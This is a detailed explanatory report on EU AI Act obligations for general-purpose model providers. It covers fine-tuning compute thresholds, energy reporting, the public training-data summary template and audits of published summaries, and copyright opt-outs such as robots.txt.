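Article 89 sets no deadline for the AI Office to answer complaints. It also does not protect the complainant's commercial relationship with the provider, so a small company may hesitate to report a provider if its whole product depends on that provider's model.

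People with a professional connection to a provider can also report suspected infringements confidentially, through an online whistleblower tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025. They are better placed than customers to know that an entry in the Form is false.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Many downstream companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when this makes them providers of a new model. The European Commission considers them providers only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test in its guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

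If a model was originally trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a company becomes a provider when it fine-tunes the model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a third of the original amount.

The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning the model takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a company would reach the threshold at about 3.3 trillion tokens. A business that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses 3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a three-thousandth of the threshold.

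The calculation assumes that the company knows the original figure. If the company cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk becomes a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². That is a thirtieth of the threshold in the example.

| Fine-tuning data | Operations | If the original compute is known | If it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
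| 1 billion tokens | 3 × 10²⁰ | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 200 billion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Not a provider | Provider |
| 4 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Provider | Provider |

The Form does not give downstream providers the model's training compute or the amount of training data from which they could estimate it. Unless the developer publishes these numbers or gives them on request, a company may have to use the fallback and apply the lower threshold. In the case shown in the second row of the table, the company would then become a provider only because it lacked a number that the developer had on file. The easiest remedy would be to mark the compute field for downstream providers too, so that they receive the figure at least to the order of magnitude.

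The estimates are also rough. The guidelines accept a 30% margin of error, so a company that estimates its fine-tuning at 9 × 10²³ operations may have used 1.17 × 10²⁴, which is above the threshold. The company would be wise to document its assumptions even if it concludes that it is not a provider.

For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. This rule is fairly clear for ordinary fine-tuning, but less so for reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, and the guidelines do not specify whether that compute contributes "directly". The answer could determine whether a company crosses the threshold.

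A company that does become a provider has to document only its modification. In the example, it would

- name the original model in the Form;
- describe the new training process, the data, the compute and the energy used for the modification;
- give downstream providers the information relevant to the change;
- have a copyright policy and publish a training summary covering the data it added.

If the company is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The company does not have to reconstruct how the original developer trained the model, which it would rarely be able to do.

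A company takes on much heavier duties if its modification brings the model's total compute above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for systemic risk. Under the guidelines, this total includes the compute behind any existing weights. If a model was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a company that added more than 7 × 10²⁴ would pass the threshold. It would then have to notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. If the original model already has systemic risk, anyone who becomes the provider of a modified version takes on those duties from the start.

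The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test and describes it as primarily forward-looking. The great majority of small companies therefore avoid duties that would make little sense for them. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risks, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals to help with dangerous requests. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a company that did this as a provider, but the company would have little warning.

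A company can also become the provider of a model without training anything. This happens when it builds the model into a product for the EU market even though the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution. The company then needs documentation for the entire model, not just for modifications, and only the developer that excluded the EU can supply most of it.

### Energy

Annex XI requires providers to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the consumption is unknown, the provider can base the figure on the computational resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

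The Form has fields for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the method of measurement. If a provider cannot estimate the energy because a hardware or cloud computing company has not supplied critical information, it may instead state what kind of information it lacks. For inference, which means running the model after release, the Form requires a benchmark of the compute for a sample task but not a figure for energy.

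Model providers do not have to publish any of these entries. They give them to the AI Office on request, and national authorities can obtain them through the Office. Annex XII does not mention energy, so the Act gives a downstream provider no clear right to the energy figures it would need to choose the more efficient of two models.

The Act's energy requirements were a compromise. According to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), the European Parliament's position of June 2023 included more ambitious climate provisions, which the negotiators then weakened, especially on inference. Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, said in 2024 that AI's effect on energy consumption had been "hardly possible to measure" and that the negotiators could not put it in measurable legal terms, Kroet reported.

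Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members of Parliament who complained about the late changes to the Code, objected to the Form's exception soon after the Code was published. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reported on 29 July that he considered the exception a violation of the Act and wanted the Commission to correct it in the adequacy assessment. The Commission found the Code adequate three days later. In October, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by the EU institutions. He argued that the exception made the transparency obligations unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

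Lagodinsky has the better reading of the text. The Act lets providers that don't know their energy use estimate it from compute, which they have to document anyway. For example, if a provider trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips that each carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and drew one kilowatt, including cooling, the training took about 2.1 million chip-hours and used about 2,100 megawatt-hours. The true figure might be half or twice that if the assumptions are poor, but this is still an estimate, and a provider that rents its chips can normally make one.

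In defence of the Form, the Act says only that the figure "may" be based on compute, and a rough estimate could mislead people who compare it with a careful measurement. But that is a reason to state the uncertainty next to the figure, not to leave the figure out.

The treatment of inference is harder to judge, because the Act refers to the energy consumption "of the model" without saying whether this includes its use. Including use would make a large difference. Running a model takes roughly two computing operations per parameter per token, so the 50-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need as much compute to process 30 trillion tokens as it did for training. A service with 100 million daily users and 10,000 tokens per user per day would reach that total in a month. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) summarises the law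 as covering both training and use. On that reading, a benchmark measured in computing operations does not meet the requirement unless the provider also converts it into energy.

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. Anjinho asked the Commission to address the energy requirements specifically and to explain why it believed it could not assess individual elements of the Code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity, a power that the Omnibus abolished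 in July.

The Commission was right that it could not rewrite the experts' text. Its claim that it could not assess individual elements is less convincing, because it can hardly judge whether a code covers the Act's obligations without looking at each of them. It could have found the Code adequate and added that the exception for energy did not satisfy Annex XI.

From April to 15 May 2026, the Commission consulted AI developers for a study on energy-efficient and low-emission AI. The study is meant to contribute to a framework for measuring energy use in both training and inference, and possibly to a public energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. A label would give customers and the public some of the information that is kept confidential in the Form.

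Anjinho closed her inquiry on 8 October 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), she encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives for energy consumption data. She cannot order the Commission to act, and her encouragement does not change what signatories have to enter in the Form. The Commission could settle the calculation method itself, because Article 53(5) allows it to adopt delegated acts on measuring compute and energy. Removing the exception from the Form would require revising the Code, and the first review is the obvious time to do that.

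## The public summary of training data

The summary of training content is the only document that Article 53 requires every provider to publish. Article 53(1)(d) applies to both open and closed models and requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed". The data fields in the Model Documentation Form contain much of the same information, but those entries are confidential.

The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed", but under recital 107 the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. A summary is therefore detailed enough if these people can act on it. "We trained on publicly available data" is not detailed enough, because an author or website owner could not act on it. Under the same recital, the summary should respect trade secrets and be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed",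 so it does not have to list every work.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) mentions several groups besides copyright holders with an interest in the summary: people whose personal data a developer has scraped, researchers studying a model's limitations, and companies that want to know whether a competitor trained on their model's output.

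The Code leaves this duty to the template that Article 53(1)(d) prescribes, which the European Commission calls the "sole guidance" for these summaries. Meta and xAI must therefore use the same template as the companies that signed the whole Code. This is probably the right arrangement, because the summaries' value depends on readers being able to compare them. The AI Office published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. It had received more than 430 responses to a consultation and comments from 111 stakeholders on its preliminary approach.

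### The three parts of the template

The first part covers general information: the provider, the model, any earlier model it builds on, the release date, the languages in the data and the date of the most recent data. The provider also ticks one of three size bands for each type of content. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and for video.

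These bands are already too coarse at the top. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares the summaries of 11 models from seven providers. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was in the same text band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The second part lists the sources of the data, and the required detail varies a great deal from one source to another.

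| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets that others compiled | Name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| Data under commercial licence from rightsholders | Whether such licences exist, and the types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data the provider scraped | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers, dates of collection, kinds of website, and a list of the top domains |
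| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data (AI-generated) | Names of the general-purpose models that produced it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Anything else | A description, for example of books the provider scanned itself |

The third part is about data processing. The provider describes how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining, and how it kept illegal content out of the training data.

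All three parts of the summary cover every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. They do not cover documents that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them. The summary may therefore not mention a news publisher's articles even if they appear in a chatbot's answers.

### Which public datasets a provider must name

A public dataset is "large" if, for any one type of content, it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type that the provider used for training. The provider measures the dataset after filtering and must not split it to get below the 3% threshold.

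Under the 3% rule, the threshold for naming a dataset is 300 billion tokens for a provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text. A collection of 200,000 books, at 130,000 tokens each, comes to 26 billion. The provider would only have to describe it in general terms with its other smaller datasets, although it may be the dataset that authors care about most. The rule selects the datasets that contributed the most text, and these often don't contain the most valuable works.

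### Two million scraped domains

For scraped data, the provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

The difference is large when a big provider and a small company have each scraped two million domains. The last row of the table assumes that the second-largest site supplied half as much text as the largest, the third-largest supplied one-third as much, and so on.

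| | Large provider | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% or 5% of domains | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Domains it must list | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Domains it may leave out | 1,800,000 | 1,999,000 |
| Share of the scraped text from listed domains | About 85% | About 50% |

Real crawls may be less concentrated in a few big sites, and both lists would then cover less of the text. The lighter rule depends on the size of the company, not of its crawl, so a well-funded start-up with a hundred employees can publish the short list for a very large model.

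MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported early uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule. The template refers to the top 10% "of all domain names", so the Commission clearly meant a tenth of the domains, not just the biggest sites that together supplied 10% of the content. In the example above, the narrower reading would cover only three domains. It is less clear how a provider should rank sites across text, images and video, since an hour of video takes up far more space than a novel. The template requires only that the list be "representative" of the different types.

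### Can an author find out whether a work was used?

| Rightsholder | Large provider's list | Small company's list | What the rightsholder still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper with 500,000 articles on its own site | Very likely includes the site | May include it | Which articles the provider copied |
| Novelist with ten stories on her own site | Probably omits the site | Almost certainly omits it | Whether the crawler ever visited |
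| Illustrator who posts on a large platform | Probably includes the platform | May include the platform | Whether her pictures were among the copies |
| Author whose novel is in a public dataset | Does not cover the dataset | Does not cover the dataset | Whether the provider used the dataset, unless it exceeds 3% |

The list is most useful to organisations with large websites of their own. It gives domains in the form "example.com", so someone who publishes on a blogging platform will at most find the platform's name. An individual author can rarely tell from the list whether a provider used a particular work. The provider may also have used a domain that isn't listed, since it can leave out 90% of them.

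The domain list covers only what the provider scraped or had others scrape for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that takes all its web text from there has no domains to list. Website owners can still search the archive for their own pages if they know which of its many editions the provider used.

The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on content from a domain that is not on the list. This would help the novelist in the table more than any list of top domains, but it is voluntary, and the notice sets no deadline for a reply. The AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work, and the notice refers rightsholders to mediation and the courts.

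A court case can fail for lack of the same information. In a dispute between the publisher Like Company and Google, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court of Justice on 3 November that a Hungarian court's questions about training were inadmissible. One reason was that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The opinion does not bind the Court, but the problem it describes is general, because the company that trained a model holds the evidence of what went into it.

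### The dispute over trade secrets

Developers regard their training data as commercially sensitive. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called it one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. *How to train your GPAI model*, a commentary on the draft template by the law firm Slaughter and May, noted that developers had become more reluctant to disclose their data, while rightsholders had long called for more transparency.

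The Commission compromised by requiring different levels of detail for different data sources and keeping the exact mix of data secret. Open Future, a civil society group, had published its own blueprint for the template. The AI Office adopted the blueprint's categories of data and its broad view of whose interests count, but replaced the precise sizes proposed there with approximate ranges. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future considered much of the substance "watered down".

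Developers have a good case for keeping the mix of their training data confidential. The proportions of code, fiction and mathematics, and the way the developer filters them, affect a model's quality and are expensive to work out. Competitors could use these details directly, and authors would gain little from them.

The case for trade secrecy is much weaker for domain names. Anyone can visit the sites, and their owners can often recognise a crawler in their server logs. The list does not have to include the amount taken from each site. A competitor might learn something from an unusual source, but most of the top domains would be unsurprising. Providers also have a reason to withhold the list because potential claimants would learn from it whom to sue. That worry is understandable, but the risk of a lawsuit is not a trade secret, and recital 107 expressly states that copyright holders should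 be able to enforce their rights.

The limited detail on licensed data is also open to question, because a journalist or novelist may not know that their publisher or collecting society signed a licence on their behalf. The summary will only confirm that the provider has some licences for text. The European Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about the agreements because they are parties to them, which is true of a publisher that signs a licence.

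The argument continues in the Commission's review of copyright rules. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported that rightsholders and AI providers could respond to the consultation until 3 November. In its submission, *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used open licences, asked for best practices and mechanisms to put the template into effect.

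### When a summary is due

A provider should publish the summary by the day it releases the model in the EU, on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on data that changes the contents of the summary, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is "materially significant". A provider that regularly adds news articles to a text model could wait for the next six-monthly update. If it added video for the first time, it would probably have to update the summary at once.

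Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but they must identify and justify each gap. A company that deleted the logs of a 2021 crawl, for example, could say so and describe the crawl in general terms. The notice makes no such allowance for later models.

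The transition can also affect new versions built on models already on the market. The summary for a new version may cover only the added data and link to the original model's summary. If the original dates from before August 2025, its summary may not exist yet, and most of the training data could remain undisclosed until 2027.

### What providers have published

At first, the largest developers published almost nothing in the required form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with brief descriptions of their data that were far less detailed than the template requires. The Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not enforce it.

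*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, January 2026), the first systematic audit of these summaries, found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller organisations and a document from Microsoft that resembled the template.

The researchers broke the template down into 242 items to check, such as whether the summary includes the provider's name. One researcher marked each item as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and another verified the marks. They then averaged the marks into a transparency score and a usefulness score, giving more weight to important items. The transparency score covered clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score covered how easily readers could find, open and understand the information.

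Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, came first with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Bria AI's Bria 3.2 and SpeakLeash's Bielik v3 scored between 71% and 95%. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. To the question of whether it used public data to train the model, Microsoft answered only that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. But Phi-4 came out in December 2024, so its summary isn't due until August 2027.

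These scores measure how well a provider filled in the template. The researchers could not check the answers because they had no access to the training data. They also chose the scoring weights themselves and had not yet tested them with rightsholders or regulators. A provider with few sources has an easier task. Bria AI, for example, trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Still, the audit shows that small organisations can complete the template well, so companies with large legal departments cannot easily argue that it is impractical.

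Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab, the Trinity College Dublin research group behind the audit, counted 39 on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker had found 80 and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have a summary but apparently don't, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and several of Google's Gemini models. The list also includes IBM's Granite 4.2, although IBM had the highest score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

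| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |

Meta has the same grades as Anthropic, which signed the whole Code, so signing seems to make little difference to the quality of a summary.

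The most important omission from the summaries is the list of domains. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the edition. The group also had trouble finding the summaries, and recommends that the AI Office host them on one portal.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) illustrates what a C+ and a D+ look like. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and gives the approximate period of collection as March 2013 to May 2026. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it lists categories of website, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", instead of domain names. When asked whether it has commercial licences with rightsholders, it ticks "Other", a box that is not in the template, instead of yes or no, and refers to "broad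 partnerships". The description of private datasets is the same as in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, apart from the model's name.

The template instructs providers to list the top 10% of domain names and suggests a downloadable file for the list. A paragraph about types of website doesn't satisfy that instruction, although OpenAI could point out that the Commission's notice describes the domain list as a summary in "summarised narrative form", which sounds more like a paragraph than a list. A newspaper that reads such a paragraph cannot tell whether OpenAI scraped its site.

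Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, the Commission contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also launched a complaint tool, separate from its reporting channel for downstream providers.

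It would be hard for the AI Office to prove that a statement in a summary is false, because it would need evidence about the training data itself. A missing domain list is much easier to prove. If the provider reports using a crawler but names no domains, the AI Office only has to read the summary.

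## The copyright policy

The copyright policy under Article 53(1)(c) sets out the rules a provider follows when copying material, while the training summary describes what the provider has copied.

### The exception for text and data mining

Training a model involves a lot of copying. A crawler saves a web page, a program strips out the menus and advertisements, and the training run reads the cleaned text. EU law gives authors and publishers the exclusive right to allow or forbid copies, even temporary ones, so each of these steps needs permission or a legal exception.

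Directive (EU) 2019/790 contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers, provided they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner". For online content, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example.

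The directive defines text and data mining widely, although rightsholders have argued that the legislators, who adopted it more than three years before ChatGPT's release, did not have generative models in mind. The definition covers any automated technique for analysing text and data to generate information, such as patterns and correlations. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also refers to reservations under Article 4(3) of the directive, which would make little sense if the exception did not cover training.

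Advocate General Szpunar also concluded, in *Like Company v Google* on 3 November 2026, that the exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The Court has not yet ruled.

The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and this duty is separate from the duty to comply with that law. A provider breaches the Act if it has no policy, even if it trained only on texts it owns. Providers may also infringe copyright despite having an excellent policy, for example if a bug in a crawler leads to a novel being copied unlawfully. The AI Office supervises the policy, while authors have to bring infringement claims in national courts.

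Under the Copyright chapter, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adherence to the Code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law. Signatories must also check that their policy complies with a member state's version of the copyright directive before they copy anything there.

### The five measures

Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard led the drafting of the copyright chapter, as Zacherl notes. The chapter does not list the evidence a signatory should keep, but its commitments imply most of it.

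Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must describe its policy in a single document, keep it up to date, apply it to all its general-purpose models on the EU market, and make particular people responsible for it. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary but doesn't require it. A signatory should be able to show the AI Office the current document, the names of the people responsible, and some evidence that they apply the policy, such as a record of data sources they rejected.

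Under Measure 1.2, on lawful access, a signatory's crawlers must not get around technical barriers such as paywalls. They must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. An EU website is meant to link to the official lists of these sites. To show compliance, the signatory would need a copy of its blocklist from the date of each crawl and logs showing that the crawler stopped at login pages.

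A paywall is harder to classify when a newspaper sends the complete article to every browser and hides it with a script until the reader pays. A crawler that reads the page's source code without running the script gets the whole text. Measure 1.2 covers "any technological denial or restriction of access" by a paywall, so a signatory should probably not collect these articles. A court might still doubt whether such a weak barrier is an "effective" technological measure, the term used in the underlying directive.

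The lists of piracy sites also cover less than the law does. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar would not let developers take works from obviously illegal sources, including shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books and papers). If no European authority has ruled against a shadow library, a signatory could crawl it without breaching the commitment on listed sites and still lack lawful access to its contents.

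Measure 1.3 requires signatories to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, the file in which a website gives instructions to crawlers, and to comply with certain other opt-out protocols. Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and offer automatic notice of changes, for example through a web feed. The best evidence of compliance would be dated copies of the robots.txt files that the crawlers found. Without them, a company would struggle to prove later that a site had not opted out.

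Signatories that run a search engine are only "encouraged" to ensure that opting out of training does not directly harm a site's place in the search index. This matters to publishers that depend on Google for readers. Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar's opinion presumes publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. The Copyright chapter has a similar weakness, since a publisher that fears losing its search traffic might not opt out.

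Measure 1.4 requires signatories to implement "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open models, warn users against them in the documentation. The measure applies whether the signatory builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company.

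To show that its safeguards work, a signatory could give the model the opening lines of well-known protected texts and count how many of the words that follow it reproduces verbatim, before and after adding each safeguard. One safeguard is to remove duplicates from the training data, because models are more likely to memorise text they have seen many times. Another is to compare each answer with an index of protected works before the user sees it. This filter can work well in the provider's own service, but a customer who downloads the model's weights can run it without the filter. The Code sets no maximum for how much text a model may reproduce.

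Measure 1.5 requires signatories to name a contact point for rightsholders and accept complaints electronically, including from collecting societies. They must handle complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time". This has no limit in days, whereas a downstream provider asking for documentation can expect an answer within 14 days. A dated log of complaints and replies would show whether a signatory handles complaints as required. Complaints must be precise and substantiated, which is difficult for an author who cannot find out whether the company visited her site.

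### What robots.txt can and cannot express

A robots.txt file is a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. The Code refers to the version that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops internet standards, published as RFC 9309 in 2022. The file consists of groups of rules, each addressed to one or more crawlers. A newspaper might write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

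User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

The first group bars GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, from the whole site. The second applies to every crawler without a group of its own. These crawlers may read everything outside the archive. They may also read the free part of the archive, because the longest matching path takes precedence. If the site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may read everything. If a server error prevents a crawler from fetching the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits.

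The file does not block crawlers, so it works only when their operators choose to obey it. Publishers also have to know the crawlers' names, so the newspaper's first group will not apply to a new crawler launched tomorrow. The newspaper could disallow all crawlers, but it would then disappear from search engines as well, unless it wrote an exception for each search engine.

Traditional robots.txt rules control whether a crawler may fetch a page, but not how the crawler's operator uses the page afterwards. A company could collect a page for a search index and later train on it. Google offers a partial solution with Google-Extended, a name that publishers can use in robots.txt to refuse AI training while still letting Google's ordinary crawler index the site. However, changing robots.txt does not remove copies from datasets that developers have already made.

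The directive lets rightsholders reserve the use of a work, but a robots.txt file applies only to the site that hosts it. This is a serious problem for photographers, whose pictures often appear on many sites they do not control. If a picture is on ten sites, and each independently has a 90% chance of blocking training crawlers, the chance that all ten block them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, a developer that obeys every robots.txt file can still collect the picture.

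Copies held by third parties raise the same difficulty. Common Crawl, the free web archive, uses its own crawler, CCBot. If a publisher blocks GPTBot but not CCBot, its pages can still enter the archive, where any developer can download them.

### Other protocols and the Commission's list

Measure 1.3 also requires signatories to comply with other machine-readable protocols that either have been adopted by an international or European standards body, or are state of the art, widely used by rightsholders, and generally agreed through discussions facilitated at EU level. Several candidate protocols attach the rights reservation to something other than a crawler's name.

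| Protocol | Where the reservation is | Advantage over ordinary robots.txt rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDM Reservation Protocol | A file on the website, the server's reply or the page's code | Refers specifically to text and data mining and can link to a licence | Still depends on the website |
| IPTC photo metadata | Inside the image file | Travels with the copy | Many platforms remove metadata |
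| C2PA content credentials | A signed record attached to the file | Readers can detect tampering | Platforms can remove this record too |
| Register based on the International Standard Content Code | A database that identifies works by a fingerprint of their content | Can find copies with no metadata | Developers must fingerprint and look up every file |
| IETF AI Preferences drafts | robots.txt or the server's reply | Separate AI training from other uses | Unfinished |

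The fingerprint approach comes closest to reserving a work wherever it appears. The content code is an international standard for identifying works, but a register would still need agreed rules on who may enter an opt-out and how to prove ownership.

In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation to draw up a list of generally agreed protocols. In comments to the Commission dated 19 October 2026, Creative Commons complained that there was no agreed standard, that developers did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, and that works' copyright status was hard to determine. It proposed a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

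In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) also called for standardised machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for when a reservation is valid. Meta and Creative Commons have different interests, so their shared demand suggests that few people benefit from the current uncertainty.

The largest companies moved before the Commission did. At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a shared opt-out from AI training. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes using ordinary robots.txt rules with a name that stands for a purpose instead of a crawler:

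```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

This would opt the whole site out of training except for its press material, and the publisher would no longer need a list of crawlers. Existing rules for all crawlers do not count as a training preference under the new system, so publishers have to add the group (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). On 1 November, none of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI honoured the opt-out yet.

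*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that all four companies had committed to supporting the signal by 2027. But the signal is one person's proposal and has no formal status at the IETF. The IETF's own AI Preferences group, whose work arose partly from the drafting of the Code, has adopted two other drafts and is still debating how to define uses outside training. The new signal also has no equivalent for search, so publishers cannot use it to say that they accept search but refuse training.

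What the signal covers will vary by company. Google will also apply it to grounding, where the Gemini chatbot looks up pages while answering a question, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

Measure 1.3 probably does not yet require signatories to obey this signal. Under RFC 9309, GPTBot looks for a group addressed to GPTBot and can ignore one addressed to an unfamiliar name. The signal would probably bind signatories under the Code only if the IETF adopted it or it passed the EU-level process. Copyright law may still require them to obey it, because rightsholders can use any appropriate means to reserve their rights. A company that has announced it can read a signal would struggle to convince a court that the signal was not machine-readable.

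### A dataset from a third party

Measures 1.2 and 1.3 cover crawlers that a signatory uses itself or has others use on its behalf. If a signatory hires a data company to crawl news sites, the company's crawler must obey robots.txt. The two measures do not apply if the signatory buys a dataset that the company had already collected on its own initiative, even if the files are identical.

The signatory is still subject to copyright law. When it copies the dataset to its own servers in the EU, it needs permission or an exception for that copy, and a rightsholder's reservation may rule out the exception. A careful buyer would ask for the crawler's name, the collection dates and the robots.txt files from that time. Common Crawl keeps the robots.txt files it encounters, so its users can check at least some of this themselves.

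*Kneschke v LAION* concerned one of the best-known datasets, a collection of nearly six billion image links and captions that AI developers used to train image generators. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke to check that the caption matched the image. The photograph came from a picture agency's website whose terms prohibited automated access, and Kneschke sued in Hamburg.

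The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 because the research exception covered LAION's copying. The court also suggested that a reservation in ordinary language might be machine-readable. The higher regional court upheld the dismissal in December 2025 and allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. It found that the general mining exception applied as well, because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could act on a reservation in ordinary language.

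The ruling doesn't clear the dataset for commercial developers. A company that follows LAION's links and downloads the pictures makes its own copies, and it can rely on the research exception only if it qualifies itself. The appeal court's reasoning also depends on the state of technology in 2021, and language models can now read terms of use quite easily. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar thinks a reservation in a website's terms may suffice if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Measure 1.3 does not clearly require signatories to read such terms, so a crawler that meets the Code's standard could miss reservations that a court considers valid.

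### Training outside the EU

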